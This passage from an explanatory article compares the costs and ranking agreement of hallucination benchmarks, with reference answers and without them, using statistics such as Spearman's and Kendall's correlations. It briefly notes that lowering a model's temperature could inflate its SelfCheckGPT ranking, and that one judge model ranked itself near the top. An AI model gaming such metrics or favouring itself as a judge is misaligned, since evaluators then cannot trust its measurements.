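A reference set can also become too easy before it pays for itself. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with web search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA, which leaves little room for improvement given the faulty questions. If the hypothetical $30,000 set lasted for only five models, evaluating them would cost $30,100, compared with $20,000 for human judgement. Spending another $10,000 on corrections would raise the break-even point from 7.5 models to about 10.

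Harder questions stay useful for longer but cost more to find. FACTS Parametric tested its candidate questions on five open models and kept only those that all five got wrong. The rejected questions still cost money to collect and test.

Keeping questions private slows this ageing, but the owner then has to run every new model itself, as Kaggle does for FACTS. Outsiders also can't report mistakes in questions they can't see. Publishing a sample helps only partly. Jackson and colleagues consider AA-Omniscience's public questions enough for an overall score but too few for results on a single subject.

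### Expert labour

HalluHard kept down the cost of its legal and medical questions by building on experts' existing work. It took 200 legal questions from an existing verified collection. A language model wrote 50 more from past California bar exams, and a law student checked them. The medical questions came from published guidelines, such as those of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. A hospital testing a model on its own unpublished procedures would have to pay for more of this work itself.

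High expert pay raises the price of both writing reference answers and judging responses by hand, so it doesn't necessarily favour judging by hand. Suppose a lawyer charges $150 an hour and needs 20 minutes either to write a reference answer or to judge a response. Each task costs $50, but the answer can be reused, so the reference becomes cheaper when a second model is tested. If writing an answer takes three times as long as judging a response, the reference becomes cheaper with the fourth model.

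### Correcting a cheap judge with a small labelled sample

A tester can also have people label a small random sample of responses and have a model judge grade all of them. Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts. People label 200 of the responses and find hallucinations in 40. The judge flags 30 of those 40 and 8 of the other 160. It also flags 128 of the 800 unlabelled responses.

The judge's flags alone give a hallucination rate of 16.6%, and the human labels alone give 20%. A better estimate combines the two. In the labelled sample, 79% of flagged responses and 6% of unflagged ones contained hallucinations. Applying these shares to all 166 flagged and 834 unflagged responses gives about 183 with hallucinations, or 18.3%.

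This is the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, meaning the values of the true hallucination rate and the judge's error rates that make the observed counts most probable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses the labelled sample to calculate a range for the share of hallucinations the judge catches and another for its false-alarm rate, and keeps the estimates within these ranges. Each range has a 75% probability of containing the true value.

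In the example, the ranges are roughly 66% to 81% for hallucinations caught and 3.6% to 7.7% for false alarms. The unconstrained estimates, 72% and 4.3%, fall within these ranges, so the constraint changes nothing. It matters when the unlabelled responses move the estimates far from those based on the labelled sample. The constraint then adds a small bias but reduces random variation.

The paper's large-sample results also show how much a cheap judge can save. With *L* labelled responses, *U* unlabelled ones and a correlation of *ρ* between the human and model verdicts, the unconstrained estimate is about as precise as one from this many human labels alone:

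*L* / (1 − *ρ*² × *U* / (*L* + *U*))

In the example, *ρ*² is about 0.49, so the 200 labels are worth about 330. At the earlier prices, $20 of automatic judging replaces about $520 of human labelling. Even with unlimited unlabelled responses, the 200 labels would be worth only about 390. If a judge's verdicts barely correlate with people's, it adds almost nothing, however many responses it grades.

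The researchers tested the constrained method on toxic-comment classification and unsafe chatbot responses, but not on hallucinations. It reduced the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true rate, by up to about 9% compared with competing methods, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. A second version sorts responses into three groups by the judge's confidence and assigns more human labels to the groups where the judge seems less certain. It reduced the error by up to about 30%, roughly what 40% more labels would achieve. Both versions helped most when labels were scarce.

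The method assumes that the human labels are correct, which is doubtful for hallucinations because FActScore's annotators were often wrong when they disagreed with SAFE. It also assumes that the labelled responses are a random sample of the same model's responses, and that the judge's error rates are the same for labelled and unlabelled responses.

The correction is harder when hallucinations are rare. If the true rate is 5%, a sample of 200 responses will contain only about ten hallucinated ones from which to estimate the share of hallucinations the judge catches. At that rate, according to the paper's formula for bias, setting the judge's false-alarm rate one percentage point too high or too low shifts the result 19 times as much as the same error in the share caught.

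Each new model needs its own labelled sample, because the judge may catch a different share of its errors. With 200 human labels and 1,000 automatic verdicts, each model would cost $820 at the earlier prices, compared with $20 for automatic grading once the $30,000 reference exists. The reference would become cheaper overall only with the 38th model. However, the correction improves only the estimate of the overall rate and doesn't show which of the 800 unlabelled responses contain hallucinations that the judge missed.

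## Whether the two approaches rank models in the same order

A company choosing between ten models mainly needs to know which ones hallucinate least on its kind of work, and may not need an exact hallucination rate for each. If tests without references rank the models in the same order as tests with them, the company could avoid the cost of writing references.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

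*Rank correlation* measures how far two tests agree on the order of the same models. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones, and unrelated rankings give values near 0. Researchers mostly use two versions, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ. Suppose two tests rank five models like this:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank on the first test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
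| Rank on the second test | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Spearman's version uses the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. For *n* models without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Four models move by one place, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Kendall's version counts pairs of models. If the tests put *C* pairs in the same order and *D* pairs in opposite orders:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

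Here eight of the ten pairs keep their order and two don't, so τ is 0.6. The same two rankings give a ρ of 0.8, so a ρ from one paper isn't comparable with a τ from another.

Chance has a large effect on ρ when there are few models. If two unrelated tests rank ten models, ρ falls outside ±0.65 about one time in twenty. With fifteen models, the limits are about ±0.52. A measured ρ of 0.66 over ten models is compatible with true values from about 0 to 0.9, and a measured ρ of 0.28 over fifteen models is compatible with true values from about −0.3 to 0.7. These ranges are slightly too narrow, because the calculation assumes the models are a random sample, and most comparisons include several models from the same family.

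### Self-consistency compared with references

*CrossCheckGPT* (2024) compared rankings by SelfCheckGPT with rankings that used references or human labels. It also proposed a method that checks a model's response against other models' answers. The table gives Spearman's ρ for both methods. Nearly all the models were small, and all are now very old.

| Task | Systems | Ranking used for comparison | SelfCheckGPT | CrossCheckGPT |
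| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | 10 | Average rank on ten benchmark scores | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA's questions | 8 | TruthfulQA's stored answers | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| HaluEval's questions | 8 | HaluEval's labels | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Descriptions of images | 9 | Human labels | −0.10 | 0.73 |
| Descriptions of what a video shows | 10 | Human descriptions | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Descriptions of a video's sound | 9 | Human descriptions | 0.60 | 0.72 |

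The biography result compares different tasks as well as different approaches. SelfCheckGPT scored the models on passages about 238 people. The other ranking came from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's rank on ten scores. The tasks behind those scores included trivia questions, news summaries and HaluEval's three tasks, which test whether a model recognises hallucinations rather than whether it avoids them. SelfCheckGPT still agreed with the overall ranking better than any of the ten scores did. The highest agreement among the ten was 0.57, for TruthfulQA, even though that score had helped to determine the overall ranking.

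For the images, two people labelled 3,237 facts in 270 descriptions, 30 from each model, and the researchers ranked the models by their share of wrong facts. SelfCheckGPT's ranking had a correlation of −0.10 with this one. With only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.6, so close agreement is unlikely, but the result doesn't show that SelfCheckGPT did worse than a random order. SelfCheckGPT's ranking had a correlation of 0.44 with a ranking from two existing image benchmarks.

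The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 1, so different temperature settings can't explain the poor result. But they found that raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 increased a model's SelfCheckGPT score by as much as 35%. A developer could improve a model's ranking by lowering its temperature.

The video results come closest to isolating the effect of a reference. People wrote two descriptions of each of 175 short videos, one of what it showed and one of its sound. A language model then checked the sentences in each system's description against the human description and, separately, against more samples from the same system. Both checks used the same responses and scoring method. The two rankings of the systems agreed well on what the videos showed and less well on their sound.

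Three of the models appear twice in each video ranking, once with a single type of input and once with both picture and sound, so there were fewer independent systems than entries in the table. The human descriptions were also incomplete. When several people described the same video, one person's description supported only 62% of the visual facts in another's and contradicted 9%. A system could therefore lose points for mentioning something that was in the video.

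### Checking models against one another

CrossCheckGPT relies on the idea that independent models are unlikely to invent the same detail. If a model says that Thomas Bouch designed the Forth Bridge, the method asks several other models to write about the bridge and counts how many of their passages fail to support the sentence. It gives more weight to models whose own answers are consistent. If model *j* has a SelfCheckGPT score of *S*ⱼ, its weight is:

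*w*ⱼ = e^(−*S*ⱼ/*T*) / Σ e^(−*S*ₖ/*T*)

The setting *T* controls how strongly the weights favour consistent models. With *T* at 0.1, two models with scores of 0.2 and 0.4 would get weights of about 88% and 12%. A model that repeats its mistakes would therefore count heavily in judging the others. The researchers chose 0.1 because it gave the highest correlation on the biographies, so the 0.82 in the table is slightly inflated. Without weights, the correlation was 0.77.

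A second version asks the other models to list possible errors in a sentence instead of writing passages of their own. Its ranking of the nine image models had a ρ of 0.98 with the human ranking, which means that only one pair of neighbours swapped places. However, the checking models could use the images as a reference. On the biographies, where they had to rely on memory, the correlation with the overall ranking was 0.57. On the videos, the correlation was only 0.54 for what they showed and 0.40 for their sound, even though the checking models had access to the material.

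The choice of checking models can also change the order. With only Llama-based checkers, Vicuna, which is also based on Llama, scored better than Mistral (42.9% against 45.7%, where lower is better). With only Mistral-based checkers, Mistral scored better (41.8% against 45.0%). With checkers from both families, the two models scored almost the same, so mixing families reduces the advantage a model gets from checkers in its own family.

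### Hallucination and general quality

Rankings by general quality are easy to find, so people may use them in place of rankings by hallucination. Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024), in *HaluEval-Wild*, published figures that allow the two to be compared. They collected 500 difficult requests from real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 wrote a reference answer to each with the help of search results, then judged whether each model's response was consistent with it. A response also passed if the model admitted it couldn't fulfil the request. When experts checked 20 of the reference answers, they found hallucinations in one, compared with four out of 20 when GPT-4 answered without search.

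The table sets these hallucination rates beside scores from MT-Bench, which measures the general quality of a chatbot's answers.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Rank | MT-Bench score | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.6% | 1 | 9.32 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.5% | 2 | 8.39 | 2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51.5% | 3 | 8.30 | 3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 4 | 6.65 | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 56.5% | 5 | 6.27 | 8 |
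| Mistral 7B | 57.4% | 6 | 6.84 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.4% | 7 | 6.86 | 4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 61.6% | 8 | 6.39 | 7 |
| Alpaca | 99.2% | 9 | 4.54 | 9 |

Spearman's ρ between the two rankings is 0.80, but most of that agreement comes from the top three models and Alpaca. Among the five models in between, ρ is −0.20. Llama 2 70B has the best MT-Bench score of the five, yet it hallucinated more often than the two smaller Llama 2 models.

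Alpaca's last place on hallucination was almost guaranteed, because Zhu and her colleagues kept only requests that had made Alpaca hallucinate. Its two figures also come from different sizes of the model, 7B for the hallucination rate and 13B for MT-Bench.

The order of the middle five is uncertain too. With 500 requests, each hallucination rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and the five rates span only seven points. Almost any two tests will rank models similarly if the models range from very weak to very strong, so a high correlation over such a group is little evidence that either test can separate models of similar quality. The correlation with MT-Bench also isn't direct evidence about judging hallucinations without a reference, because MT-Bench rewards many other qualities.

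### Tests with references also disagree

If reference-based tests all produced the same ranking, a different order from a reference-free test would be a clear sign of a problem. They don't. In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues published scores for 15 models on all four FACTS benchmarks: Grounding (answers from a supplied document), Parametric (answers from memory), Multimodal (questions about images) and Search (answers found with a search tool). Spearman's ρ between each pair, calculated from those scores, is as follows:

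| | Parametric | Multimodal | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Parametric | – | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Multimodal | – | – | −0.10 |

OpenAI's o3 came 14th on Grounding and fourth on Parametric. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on Grounding and Multimodal and second on Parametric, but 13th on Search. Sampling error can't explain changes this large. The 95% interval around o3's Grounding score of 36.2% is about two points either way, and the model in fourth place scored 69.0%. But sampling error could easily change the order of the models in eighth, ninth and tenth place, which were within 1.4 points of one another.

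These benchmarks test different skills. A model can remember many facts and still add unsupported details to a summary, and a model that remembers little can do well with a search tool. Google averages the four results into an overall FACTS Score, so two models with similar scores may suit different jobs.

The leaderboard scores in *CrossCheckGPT* show even less agreement. Its table compares nine of them in 36 pairs, with an average ρ of only 0.06 and 15 negative values. A test of trivia knowledge and a measure of factual accuracy in news summaries had a ρ of −0.72. For two measures of news summaries, each using its own articles and scoring method, ρ was −0.03. HaluEval's summary and dialogue tasks agreed fairly well (0.67), but its question-answering task correlated with them at only 0.30 and 0.20.

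The models were of similar size, so small differences in score could easily change their order. The values also appear to cover only nine models. If so, one or two of the 36 values would be expected to fall beyond ±0.70 by chance, and only the −0.72 did. The table gives no good evidence that these tests measure the same thing, but it covers too few models to rule it out.

Tests rank models more similarly when their tasks are alike. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generate new factual questions from Wikipedia and check each reply against an answer from the same source. They compared their ranking with those from three older tests, apparently over 20 models, since they count 190 pairs of models. Kendall's τ was 0.695 with SimpleQA and 0.653 with TriviaQA, both of which also test factual recall. With TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it was only 0.289, which isn't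 statistically significant. Spearman's ρ was 0.841, 0.798 and 0.406, respectively.

The benchmark's ranking agrees with SimpleQA's (τ = 0.695) almost as well as it agrees with the rankings from its own reruns. Deniz and colleagues generated the benchmark three times and reported a stability score of 0.868, which converts to an average τ of about 0.74 between runs. The rankings vary partly because the scores are so close together, with 13 of the 14 models in the paper's main table scoring between 85.6% and 92.9%. The true stability may be higher, because another regeneration, in which different models helped to set the difficulty, produced a τ of 0.97.

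Bang and colleagues also found that models ranked in a similar order on SimpleQA and on HalluLens's short questions, which are much alike.

### The same answers, scored differently

The treatment of abstentions also affects the ranking on HalluLens's short questions. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 83% of them. Of the 13 models, it had the fourth-lowest share of wrong answers among the questions it attempted, but the lowest share of correct answers among all the questions. The two measures' rankings of the 13 models have a Spearman's ρ of only 0.60.

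The rankings differ more on HalluLens's questions about things that don't exist. The ranking of models by how rarely they treated an invented thing as real barely correlates with their share of correct short answers (0.05). GPT-4o came first on correct answers but tenth on invented things, while Llama 3.1 8B came last on correct answers but second on invented things. Which of the two does better therefore depends on whether a test rewards knowledge or caution.

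Abstention mattered much less in Deniz and colleagues' results, because the models declined to answer only 2.3% of the questions on average. Counting abstentions as successes produced almost the same ranking as leaving them out of the score (τ = 0.93). A tester can therefore check how often the models abstain before worrying about how to score abstentions.

Automatic measures can also score abstentions in opposite directions. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied several hallucination measures to responses from 37 language models. One measure compares the meaning of a response with the source text, so it gave low scores to Google's early Gemma models, which often declined to answer. GPT-4, used as a judge, gave them higher scores because it identified their abstentions.

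Other differences had nothing to do with abstention. On some data, larger models scored worse on the similarity measure but better when GPT-4 judged them, so the choice of measure could reverse the order of a small model and a large one. Kulkarni and colleagues also found mostly weak correlations between the measures' scores for individual responses. These correlations don't directly show how the measures would rank models, because errors on single responses can cancel out when a tester averages scores over thousands of responses.

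### When only the checker changes

Averaging doesn't help if a checker makes more mistakes on some models than on others, as in the earlier example where model A wrongly ranked above model B. Tamber and colleagues compared two automatic rankings of ten models with a ranking from the human labels in FaithBench. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge, which is given labelled examples, put six in the wrong order, and Vectara's existing leaderboard, which used the HHEM classifier, put 16 in the wrong order. Ignoring ties, these counts correspond to a τ of about 0.73 for FaithJudge and 0.29 for the leaderboard.

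The larger disagreement may have causes other than the classifier. The leaderboard covered many more articles than FaithBench, which is deliberately hard. The human ranking also changed depending on whether Tamber and colleagues counted unwanted, benign or questionable hallucinations, so even people who can see the document don't produce a single correct order.

Judges can disagree about rates and still mostly agree about ranks. Three FaithJudge judges gave widely different counts for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but two of them, o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, ranked it as the model with the fewest hallucinations. The third judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash itself, ranked o3-mini first with a count of 29 and itself second with 31.

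In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) studied how often checkers give misleading comparisons when the task and the responses are fixed. They tested five checkers on human-labelled datasets, always giving them the source document. For each pair of systems, they examined whether the human labels showed a statistically significant difference in error rates, and whether the checker's verdicts led to the same conclusion. The two conclusions differed for 26% of pairs on average with GPT-4 Turbo, and for 20% with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained for checking.

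In these mistakes, a checker either reported a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that they did show. No checker made the more serious mistake of finding one system significantly better when the human labels showed that the other was. So in these tests, checkers with a reference were fairly safe for large differences and unreliable for small ones.

The checkers' errors could still favour certain systems. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the remaining errors by 7.3 percentage points for small models but by 0.8 points for large ones. The checkers also tended to reject correct statements that heavily paraphrased the document, and to miss small errors in text that closely copied it. A model that paraphrases its sources could therefore rank below an equally accurate model that copies them.

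### Close scores and small samples

Even a perfect judge will sometimes rank two models in the wrong order if it grades too few responses. Suppose model A hallucinates in 10% of responses and model B in 12%. If a perfect judge grades 500 separate responses from each, B will appear to hallucinate less often than A in about 16% of tests. With 5,000 responses from each, this would happen in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

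Godbole and Jia found that most pairs of systems in their data were statistically indistinguishable, because the systems were similar and there were few labelled examples of each. Their datasets contained at most six systems, which they considered too few for reliable rank correlations. A study of rankings therefore needs many responses from each model to make the model's position more certain, and many models to make the correlation between two tests more certain.

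Small samples can also hide a real relationship when a benchmark averages unlike tests. In a comparison of safety rankings, Deniz and colleagues found a τ of −0.016 (95% interval −0.394 to 0.360) between an existing benchmark's overall score and their new test. When they kept only the older tests that, like theirs, measured refusals of harmful requests, τ rose to 0.670. The relationship was then clear, but the estimate of its strength was still imprecise, with an interval from 0.478 to 0.841.

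### A test that would isolate the reference

To find out how references affect rankings, a tester would have to grade the same responses from many models twice, giving the judge a reference only once. The judge, its instructions and the treatment of abstentions would have to stay the same. Any difference between the rankings could then not be due to different tasks or scoring rules.

Sampling error would still lower the correlation. To estimate how much, the tester could split the prompts at random into two halves, rank the models on each half using references, and correlate the two rankings. Suppose this gives a τ of 0.75. If ranking the models with references on one half and without them on the other also gives about 0.75, removing the references has made little difference to the order. If it gives 0.30, removing them has changed the order considerably.

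The test would need far more models than most existing comparisons use. A ρ of 0.8 is compatible with true values from about 0.3 to 0.95 when measured over ten models, and from roughly 0.6 to 0.9 over 40. The test would also need many models of similar ability, since HaluEval-Wild's results show that a few very strong and very weak models can produce a high correlation by themselves.

Agreement between the two rankings wouldn't prove that either was right. A judge that ignored the reference and relied on its memory would produce the same verdicts under both approaches. People would therefore have to check a random sample of each model's responses against reliable evidence. This would also show whether the judge missed more errors from some models than others, for example because those models sounded more confident or came from the judge's own developer.

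Two studies have carried out parts of this test. The video comparison in *CrossCheckGPT* kept the responses fixed, but it covered only nine or ten systems and compared references with self-consistency, not with a judge working from memory. Krumdick and colleagues had judges grade the same responses with and without expert answers, but they measured agreement on individual responses and used responses from only six models.

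The full version would be cheap to run on a benchmark with stored answers, because the benchmark's owner already has responses from many models and verdicts made with references. If the owner keeps the same judge, the only new automatic grading is the round without the stored answers. At the two cents per verdict assumed earlier, grading 500 responses from each of 40 models would cost $400, plus the human checks.
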